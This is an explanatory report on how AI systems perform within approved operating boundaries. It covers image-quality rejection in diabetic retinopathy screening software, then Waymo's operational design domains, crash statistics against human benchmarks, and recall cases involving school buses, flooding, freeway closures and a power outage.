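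The share of unusable images has varied widely at other clinics. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of screening in practice, found that between 3 and 24 percent of images were ungradable in several deployments. Cataracts or other clouding of the eye caused difficulties in six studies. At Temple University in Philadelphia, 42.5 percent of images from nine primary care sites were unusable, compared with 14.5 percent from two eye clinics, according to a 2024 conference report in The Hospitalist. All the operators had been trained, but some of the primary care images showed an eyelid or the curtains.

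| Setting | Conditions | No usable picture or result |
|---|---|---|
| American trial (Abràmoff and colleagues) | New operators, drops if needed | 3.9% of patients |
| German hospital (Poschkamp and colleagues) | Trained staff, no drops | 33.3% of patients |
| Thai clinics (*Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*) | Busy nurses, poor light | Over 20% of images |
| Philadelphia primary care (The Hospitalist) | Trained medical assistants | 42.5% of images |
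| Philadelphia eye clinics (The Hospitalist) | Trained ophthalmic photographer | 14.5% of images |

A quality check can also be too lenient. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes a program at a community health centre in Moga, India, that accepted 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders considered 50 of the eyes ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts, and the program caught only 8 percent of the 50. Its near-complete coverage therefore included dozens of people whose results were based on a picture that a trained grader could not read, and some of them needed an eye doctor for the cataract alone.

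Some recent studies still report accuracy only for pictures that pass the image check. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study from Liberia, evaluated its system among participants with gradable pictures. Researchers also differ on which pictures they consider ungradable. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), for example, counted a picture as ungradable whenever its two quality controllers disagreed.

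### Who pays for a refusal

A strict quality check makes the software's published accuracy look better but puts a burden on the patient, the nurse and the specialist. The German figures give an idea of how large that burden can be. If the hospital referred everyone who tested positive and everyone without a result, it would send 900 of its 1,716 patients to an ophthalmologist. Screening would still save almost half of the examinations, but 571 of the 900 patients would be referred only because their pictures were missing or refused and the software had no result for them. Of those 571, 441 had no disease that called for a referral.

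Referral also protects patients only if they attend their appointments. In the Temple study, the follow-up rate was 58 percent for the primary care sites and 80 percent for the eye clinics. If the 130 ill German patients without a result had followed up at the lower rate, about 55 would have gone unexamined. The gate would then have left about three times as many ill people without care as IDx-DR did by wrongly clearing 18 ill patients it had accepted.

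### Changing the clinic or changing the model

None of these studies compares the cost of improving a clinic with that of improving the software. They do suggest that checking whether an expert can read the rejected images would help decide which to try first.

At the German hospital, an ophthalmologist who looked at the same undilated pictures could grade 1,217 patients, only 72 more than IDx-DR. The software's image check was therefore not much too strict, and the obvious remedy was better pictures. In the American trial, dilating drops made it possible to get results for about 85 percent of the participants who would otherwise have had none. At that rate, about 90 German patients would have gone without a result instead of 571. The drops take up to half an hour to work and blur the patient's vision for some hours, but the wait is usually less of a burden than a separate appointment with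 a specialist.

In one study in the *Barriers and Enablers* review, the software rejected 36 percent of images, while the ophthalmologist rejected only 16 percent. Buying lamps and retraining staff could have left much of the problem unsolved at that clinic, because the software was rejecting images that a person could use. The Thai nurses suspected that Google's system did the same. Google's quickest remedy was to send the rejected images to the specialists who used to read them, without changing the rooms or the model. That works only if a country has enough specialists, and Thailand had a shortage.

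Poschkamp and colleagues also ran a rival program, RetCAD, on the same pictures. RetCAD gives every picture a disease score from 0 to 5, even when it marks the quality as too low. At the maker's settings, it flagged only 70 percent of the ill patients who had pictures. When the researchers lowered the referral threshold to just above 0.1, it flagged 94 percent. If patients without pictures were also referred, the hospital would refer 766 people at the new threshold, compared with 900 using IDx-DR, and each program would miss two severe cases. Poor pictures evidently contain some useful information that a strict quality check discards. However, the researchers chose the new threshold using the same patients they tested it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse elsewhere.

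Adjusting a threshold takes very little work once a hospital has a few hundred examined patients to check it against. Larger changes to a model take more, partly because of regulation. The FDA's decision on IDx-DR includes a protocol that defines how much the maker may alter the software without applying for clearance again.

The maker has since made a larger change of this kind. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new version for a cheaper, handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. This should make screening affordable for more clinics. But *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) cites a drop of about 20 percent in gradable pictures when field workers use handheld cameras without a stand on undilated pupils. The company kept essentially the same image-quality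 check and again paired the system with a single model of camera.

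## Fleet statistics: robotaxi crashes inside approved areas

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver inside areas the company had approved. Several groups have compared the crashes on those miles with the crashes of people driving in the same cities. The meaning of the comparison depends on what the boundary consists of and how the operator keeps a car inside it.

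### What an operational design domain contains

The usual definition of an ODD comes from J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International. Like BSI's definition, it describes an ODD as the conditions that engineers designed a system or feature for, including limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. One car can have several ODDs, such as one for parking itself and another for driving on freeways.

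ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), also numbered J3016, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 3 system does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD) but may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, must be able to reach a safe state without help from anyone in the car. A Level 5 system would have no ODD limits, but none exists yet.

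ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of a standard called ISO 34503, groups the conditions in an ODD under three headings:

- Scenery elements stay in one place. They include roads, junctions, signs, bridges and temporary structures such as roadworks. A drawbridge counts as scenery because it opens and closes without changing its location.
- Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and the car's data connection.
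- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself.

This list includes wind and temperature, which the six-part code by Betz and colleagues leaves out. Under the draft, a general term in an ODD covers everything that falls under it. Listing "rain" includes every kind of rain, so a developer whose car can handle only light rain must specify this, for example as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Conditions can also depend on one another. For example, a car might be allowed to drive at 70 km/h on a dry road but only 40 km/h in rain.

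ISO distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, which is the real-world conditions the system may meet where it is deployed. A car designed for light rain and deployed in Atlanta has thunderstorms in its target domain but not in its ODD. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything in the target domain. A developer can list construction zones, for instance, but not every way a crew might arrange its cones.

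The ODD is therefore the accepted set that engineers intend. The accepted set they get depends on how well the operator enforces it.

### Keeping a car inside its domain

Suppose an operator's ODD allows driving in one city, on surface streets, in light rain. A rider requests a trip at five in the afternoon.

The map check comes first. It can take place before the driving system does anything because J3016 excludes choosing destinations and waypoints from the driving task. Waymo checks destinations and routes at this stage. A map check is reliable, but it works only for conditions that last long enough to be mapped.

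Next, the operator decides whether cars should be on the road. J3016 calls the party that puts driverless cars into service the dispatching entity, and one of its jobs is to verify that each car is ready. If heavy rain is forecast for five, the operator declares a weather hold and stops taking requests. Forecasts cover wide areas and several hours, so the operator will refuse some trips that would have stayed dry. In this case, showers are forecast after six, so the trip goes ahead.

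During the trip, the car has to compare current conditions with the ODD. ISO calls for it to predict when it will leave the ODD, early enough to respond. ISO also allows an ODD to set time limits on conditions, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. A thermometer can show whether it is too cold, but no single instrument can show whether a puddle is too deep or a lane is closed. For those, the car relies largely on the same cameras and learned models that it uses to drive, so an unfamiliar scene can cause the driving and the check to fail at the same time.

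At 5:20 the rain becomes too heavy. ISO gives three possible responses: the car can ask a person to take over, continue in a restricted mode, or carry out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which ends in a stable state called the minimal risk condition. A robotaxi has no driver to ask, so it might slow down and look for somewhere to park. In an example from J3016, a driverless car in a geofenced city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. The car may briefly drive outside its ODD while doing this, since stopping immediately could be more dangerous. If the failure disables the driving system altogether, a separate function stops the car in its path.

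A stopped car still carries some risk. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash involving a Waymo stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. The safest place to stop depends on the road, so an operator that adds a new type of road to the ODD must also plan how its cars will leave that road.

### Waymo's crash record

On September 24, Waymo (2026) released its crash data through June. The comparison covers surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and counts every crash regardless of fault. The crash counts in this table are calculated from the rates and differences Waymo publishes.

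| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges are calculated from the crash counts, with the human rate taken as exact. They reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the human benchmark, which are probably the larger source of uncertainty in the injury and airbag comparisons.

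The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash. These are the main types among crashes with a reported injury:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% |
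| Between vehicles side by side | 12 | 68 | 82% |
| Following an earlier collision | 23 | 55 | 59% |
| Front to rear | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In Waymo's, the other driver is usually the one behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used federal reports from all driverless operators and found that, in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the driverless car from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers the two are equally common. A geofence cannot keep out inattentive drivers, so it makes sense that the reduction in crashes relative to human drivers is smallest for this type.

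A car that is hit from behind may have helped cause the crash by braking suddenly. Understanding AI's review of 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment, from August 2025 to March 2026, found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always too cautious. Jang looked for signs that driverless cars make rear-end crashes more likely and found that they were standing still at impact in 52 percent of such crashes, compared with 65 percent for human-driven cars. The lower share is reassuring about unexpected stops, but it does not show how often the cars that were still moving had braked hard.

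### Matching the human benchmark

Crash rates differ between cities and between parts of the same city, so a national average would be a poor comparison. Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles, exclude freeways, and then weight each part of a county by how much Waymo drives there.

In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 7 downtown. They do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs, so their citywide average is 3. Robotaxis that split their miles equally between the two areas should be compared with a weighted benchmark of 4.5. If the robotaxis' own rate is 0.9, it is 70 percent below the citywide average but 80 percent below the weighted benchmark. The weighting is fair, but the estimated reduction depends on its accuracy.

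The researchers also have to use the same measure for Waymos and human drivers, so they count crashed vehicles per mile for both. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, while a crash between a Waymo and another car usually involves one Waymo. Counting human crashes instead of crashed vehicles would nearly halve the human rate and make Waymo look much worse than it is.

Waymo also raises the human injury benchmark to account for crashes that people do not report to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that these make up 32 percent of injury crashes. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit every city. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and still shows a reduction of 82 percent,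 which suggests that under-reporting explains little of the overall result.

The available mileage data are annual averages, so the human benchmark cannot account for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The benchmark also includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that these drivers are part of the traffic its cars replace, and that nobody knows how many miles they drive. Comparing robotaxis with all drivers shows whether replacing average drivers would reduce crashes, but a city choosing between robotaxis and sober professional drivers would need a different comparison.

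Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Jang summarises their 2024 paper, which covered 7.1 million miles and found an injury crash rate 80 percent below the human rate. Jang also summarises a 2025 paper, which covered 56.7 million miles and found that crashes at intersections fell the most.

### Independent checks and disputes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of operators' reports to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers removed duplicates and events that were not really crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the qualifying crashes in about 50 million miles.

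TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only 64 crashes, so given chance variation alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent. IIHS found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, whereas Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. Unlike Waymo's figure, the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that California police data leave out many of these crashes, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. This cannot be the whole explanation, because IIHS found a 71 percent reduction in Los Angeles,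 which is also in California. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

Another dispute concerns empty cars. Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt. Jang examined 167 of the more severe driverless crashes and found that 44 percent of those with a passenger aboard caused an injury, compared with 14 percent of those involving an empty car. The rate for comparable human crashes was 66 percent. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes.

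Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag result shows that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction. As a rough estimate, if crashes involving empty cars caused injuries as often as Jang found for occupied ones, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to about 72 percent.

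Part of Waymo's advantage could also come from its cars being new, since many human-driven cars are old and lack modern safety equipment. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on a study that addresses this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than drivers of the latest generation of cars. Because people outside Waymo make these claims, the study is also a partial check on whether Waymo reports all its crashes.

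Some safety advocates consider the data incomplete, according to the journalist Andrew J. Hawkins. Crash statistics by design leave out some failures, such as a robotaxi blocking a street and delaying an ambulance without a collision. A safe stop can therefore improve the safety record while shifting the burden to other people on the road.

IIHS concluded that the current reporting system could not support continuous monitoring of a much larger fleet. Operators must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for the other companies.

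### Separating the driver from the boundary

The crash statistics compare Waymo's cars with human drivers inside the approved areas. To measure the boundary's effect, researchers would have to compare Waymo's cars inside the areas with the same cars outside them. Inside, the cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If the outside rate were 0.7, the boundary would hardly matter, and if it were 6, the boundary would prevent most of the crashes the cars would otherwise have. The published figures fit both possibilities equally well. Tests outside the boundary with a specialist behind the wheel wouldn't give the true outside rate, because the specialist would prevent some of the crashes.

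Matching by location removes only some of the boundary's effect from the comparison. Human drivers keep driving in storms when Waymo suspends service, and their crashes count towards the benchmark. Suppose that 2 percent of human miles are driven in such weather, at four times the usual crash rate. Excluding those miles would lower the benchmark by almost 6 percent, and the reduction would fall from 82 to 81 percent. Suspending service in storms is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference, unless such weather is far more common or dangerous than assumed here.

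Route planning is harder to assess because a planner can avoid an awkward left turn without leaving the neighbourhood, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for individual turns. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The driverless cars may be better at these turns or may make fewer of them.

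Some evidence suggests that a boundary is not enough by itself. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless services in San Francisco and found that Cruise had more crashes per mile than Waymo, its competitor at the time. Both companies ran limited services in the same city, so the difference probably came at least partly from the cars. The comparison covers fewer than 2 million driverless miles and mostly minor crashes, and the two companies did not drive exactly the same streets at the same hours.

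### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Severe events are rarer, so estimating their rate takes more miles, as Waymo explained in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). For deaths, the extreme case, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of about 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022.

Let r be the human death rate per mile. If a fleet had the same rate, its chance of driving M miles without a death would be e^(−rM). To show with 95 percent confidence that the fleet's rate is lower, this chance must be no more than 5 percent:

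e^(−rM) ≤ 0.05, so M ≥ 3.00 / r

If r is 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive about 224 million miles without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 354 million miles, and two deaths raise it to 470 million.

Waymo has driven more than 224 million miles but says it has not driven enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes. Its data combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show that those miles were free of deaths. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. If the right rate for city streets were half the national one, the required mileage would double to about 450 million.

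A safe fleet can also fail this test by chance. A fleet whose true death rate was half the human one would have only a 22 percent chance of driving 224 million miles without a death. It would need about 1.4 billion miles to have roughly an 80 percent chance of showing that it was safer. At the pace of April to June, when Waymo added 50.7 million miles, reaching that total would take over five more years. If deaths were down by 80 percent, as injury crashes are, 470 million miles would very probably be enough.

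Simulation can provide evidence sooner. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. A study of human drivers' crashes cannot show whether the software would make fatal mistakes of its own.

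### How stable the performance is

A bounded domain should make performance predictable as well as good. Waymo's five cities offer a test of this because they differ in traffic, street layout and how often human drivers crash.

| City | Waymo injury crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 52 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 55 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
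| Los Angeles | 58 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 11 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 7 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate is only about a fifth higher. Chance could easily explain the differences among Waymo's five rates, although its rate may really be somewhat higher in Los Angeles than in Phoenix. The reductions vary between cities mainly because the human rate varies. An operator planning to enter a similar city could therefore predict its own injury rate there better from Waymo's rates elsewhere than from the local human rate.

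The record has also been steady over time. Waymo's figures through March imply 156 injury crashes in 220.6 million miles, or 0.71 per million. The next three months added about 27 in 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million. That drop could be chance, and late reports may still add to the newer figure, but there is no sign of a rise, even though the mix of streets changed. The benchmark for San Francisco fell from 7.25 to 6.71, probably because more of the driving took place in quieter parts of the Bay Area.

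These results support the claim of stable performance for crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, on surface streets in areas Waymo chose. The overall rate of serious-injury crashes is clearly low, but three crashes are too few to compare cities or years. Atlanta had none when about two were expected, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of having none. The data do not yet support a conclusion about deaths.

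Minor crashes are also hard to judge. In June 2025, NHTSA changed its rules so that operators no longer have to report every crash with slight damage. They must still report one if their own car hit something, but often don't have to if another car hit theirs. No data on human drivers follow the same rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its minor crashes with theirs.

A steady injury rate can hide a condition that the cars handle badly every time. If the cars met such a condition once every 10 million miles and injured someone each time, the fleet would have had about 27 of these crashes so far. They would account for 0.1 of the 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and someone would have to read the individual reports to find them.

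## Case reports: robotaxi failures inside the approved area

Recall reports describe some of the failures that may not show up in a steady injury rate. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls with NHTSA, all for failures on roads where it had approved its cars to drive.

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a Part 573 report with NHTSA explaining what went wrong, how the company found out and what it will do. Waymo owns all its cars and updates them itself, so its recalls don't involve returning cars to a dealer. The number of recalled vehicles is the number running the same software, and Waymo's reports put the share with the defect at 100 percent even when only a dozen cars have malfunctioned. Because the company writes the reports, they are good evidence about dates and causes but weaker evidence about how often something happened.

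### School buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and other states have similar laws. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping or slowing for these buses and then driving on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software has a feature that keeps cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With that release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to make room.

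The feature had not caused this behaviour before, and neither the boundary nor the buses had changed. In terms of the error bound, the input frequencies q(x) stayed the same while the failure rate e(x) rose for one kind of input. An input gate can't detect this change because the inputs are the same.

In the earliest event Waymo knows of, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo changed the model to prioritize staying still for a school bus over getting out of its way, but didn't change the boundary of the approved area. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

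School officials in Austin wanted the boundary changed too. They documented 19 violations, including one in which a car started moving while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Atlanta's schools recorded six. The Austin district reported five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo had announced software updates. It asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district said that Waymo refused, and CBT News reports that the company did not explain why. The halt would have addressed only part of the problem, because buses pick up children all along their routes. To cover the routes as well, Waymo would have had to keep its cars off many ordinary streets twice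 a day.

A failure in January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Unlike the over-confident cars that worry Koopman, this one requested help. The November correction could not have prevented the assistant's wrong answer.

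In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars to determine whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after Waymo finished installing the correction. The correction could still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year then passed before the inquiry opened. Suppose cars had passed 20 buses in those two months and 30 in the next twelve. Most incidents would have come after the correction, although the monthly number had fallen from 10 to 2.5. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the real total is not public and that an inquiry is not a finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

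### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Electrek (2026) reported that the flood carried the car into Salado Creek and that recovering it took days. Another flood incident had occurred in the city about two weeks earlier.

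In San Antonio, the robotaxi detected the hazard but responded incorrectly. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for a potentially impassable lane on faster roads.

The same day, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to narrow the approved scope of operation, excluding more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded high-speed road. This interim remedy covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to the company, required an amended report describing that remedy.

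The narrower boundary failed a month later. On May 20, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. Waymo told the city's newspaper, AJC (2026), that the streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory, and that these alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. A follow-up by AJC (2026) reported that one car needed recovery and the storm held up "a handful" of others. Pulling over for safety, a minimal risk manoeuvre, requires a dry place to park. A rider named Knudsen said her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a church's flooded parking lot.

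Waymo then suspended service in five cities in Georgia and Texas. Within a month, its exclusion had grown from certain roads at certain times to whole cities. The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by a storm, such as a water main break, and Waymo did not answer. A weather rule would not cover that kind of flooding, so the car would have to rely on its driving software, which had failed in San Antonio.

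### Freeway closures from April to November 2026

The freeway failures began in Phoenix, where one Waymo on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The road authority had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have marked them on its maps. The cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracks and responds to closures.

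On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the construction zone. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said the car "started freaking out" as it approached the point where the lanes merged.

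Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving the next day. On May 21 the company announced a pause in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami to "integrate recent technical learnings", according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. NHTSA's June 17 letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), lists the restriction as the interim remedy for 3,871 vehicles.

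The final remedy changed both the model and the procedures around it. From June 16, Waymo installed software that is better at recognising construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. The company also improved its methods for identifying planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one. It began to resume freeway operations on June 25, and by June 29 every driverless car had the new software. Barmann dated the return of freeway rides to late July, so the cars were probably back on freeways some weeks before riders in San Francisco could take freeway trips.

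*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The Burlingame entries happened on November 5. The car that tried to get past the Highway Patrol did so on November 6, during a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which officers slow all lanes by driving across them. The car briefly went onto the shoulder, and Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

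The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's freeway driving on November 11. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars' repeated entries into work zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The spokesperson said the entries had continued after the restrictions and corrections that followed May 18. According to Waymo's list, closed-lane incidents had been happening since October.

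Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. One covers closed freeway lanes; its remedy is unfinished, and the cars are staying off freeways for now. The other covers police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished correcting the software on November 6. Here too, the car registered the condition and responded properly at first, and the remedy changed only the model.

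Press accounts disagree about the size of these recalls. Rivers, working from the recall documents, gives 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871. The June recall, which covered only fifth-generation systems approved for freeways, has the same figure, so someone probably carried the number over by mistake.

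Twelve of the 13 entries in the spring took place on two days. The earlier estimate of how often a fleet meets a rare condition assumed that encounters are independent, but encounters with closures are not. Cars running the same software will tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, whereas human drivers' responses to a badly marked closure will vary. Counting incidents therefore exaggerates the number of separate problems. Because the cars share software, staff who notice one entry quickly can also block that stretch of road for every other car.

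### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections long enough to block traffic. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the next day.

The cars had recognized the dark lights. Waymo said afterwards that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The outage produced so many requests at once that some answers came late, and the cars waited where they were.

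A small change in demand can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The streets are then full of stopped cars, even if staff answer every request correctly.

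No boundary set in advance could have excluded the power outage. Waymo suspended service for a night, which temporarily reduced the approved area to nothing. It then said it would give the software information about outages so that cars could cross intersections more decisively where the traffic lights are out.

### Whether a map can exclude conditions that move

Most of these conditions don't stay in one place, and some of them last only minutes.

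| Condition | Could a map exclude it in advance? | Did the car detect it? | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus with signals on | Only by closing bus routes at school times | Yes | Software |
| Flooded road (San Antonio) | Partly, using forecasts | Yes | Boundary |
| Planned freeway closure (Phoenix) | Yes, if the operator has the schedule | No | Boundary |
| Coned-off freeway lane (Bay Area) | Only if planned and on schedule | Not always | Boundary |
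| Police traffic break | Only by closing freeways | Unclear | Boundary |
| Officer directing traffic | No | Yes, at first | Software |
| Power cut | No | Yes | Service suspended |

A fixed map can exclude a moving condition only by excluding everywhere it might appear. It can exclude freeway roadworks and traffic breaks by excluding all freeways. But school buses and officers directing traffic can appear on almost any street, so excluding them would leave very little of the city.

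An operator can instead keep updating the map, as Waymo tried to do for planned closures. The boundary is then only as accurate as the information used to update it. Suppose a road authority schedules a closure from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., but the crew puts out its first cones at 9:40. A map based on the schedule would route cars into the cones for 20 minutes. Blocking the road on the map for an extra hour at each end would solve this, but cars would lose access for nine hours instead of seven. In Atlanta, similarly, the water arrived before the warning.

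Only the car's own check during the trip could catch a burst main or a traffic break, and that check helps only if the car then responds correctly. In San Antonio the car detected the problem and kept going. The cars also detected the school buses, the officer and the dark signals, but then did the wrong thing or did nothing for too long. These were ordinary parts of city driving, not unusual inputs that the restrictions had failed to exclude. Better detection would have helped in Phoenix, and perhaps in the Bay Area, but for the other failures Waymo had to change how the software behaved.

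### Narrowing the boundary as a remedy

The recall dates show that a restriction is much faster than a repair. Waymo restricted its service on the day of the San Antonio flood and within a day of the seven Bay Area entries. The school-bus correction reached the last car eight weeks after the earliest known event, and the cars kept passing school buses in the meantime. The freeway software took six weeks from May 18 to reach every driverless car, but the freeway restriction kept the cars away from freeway roadworks during that time.

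How well a restriction works depends on how closely it matches the hazard. A ban on freeways prevents every entry into a freeway work zone, but it also prevents every freeway trip. The flood restriction ruled out far fewer trips at first because it applied only where and when the risk seemed high, but it relied on a prediction of where the water would be, and that prediction was wrong in Atlanta. Waymo then suspended service in whole cities, which removed the need for an accurate prediction but ruled out far more trips.

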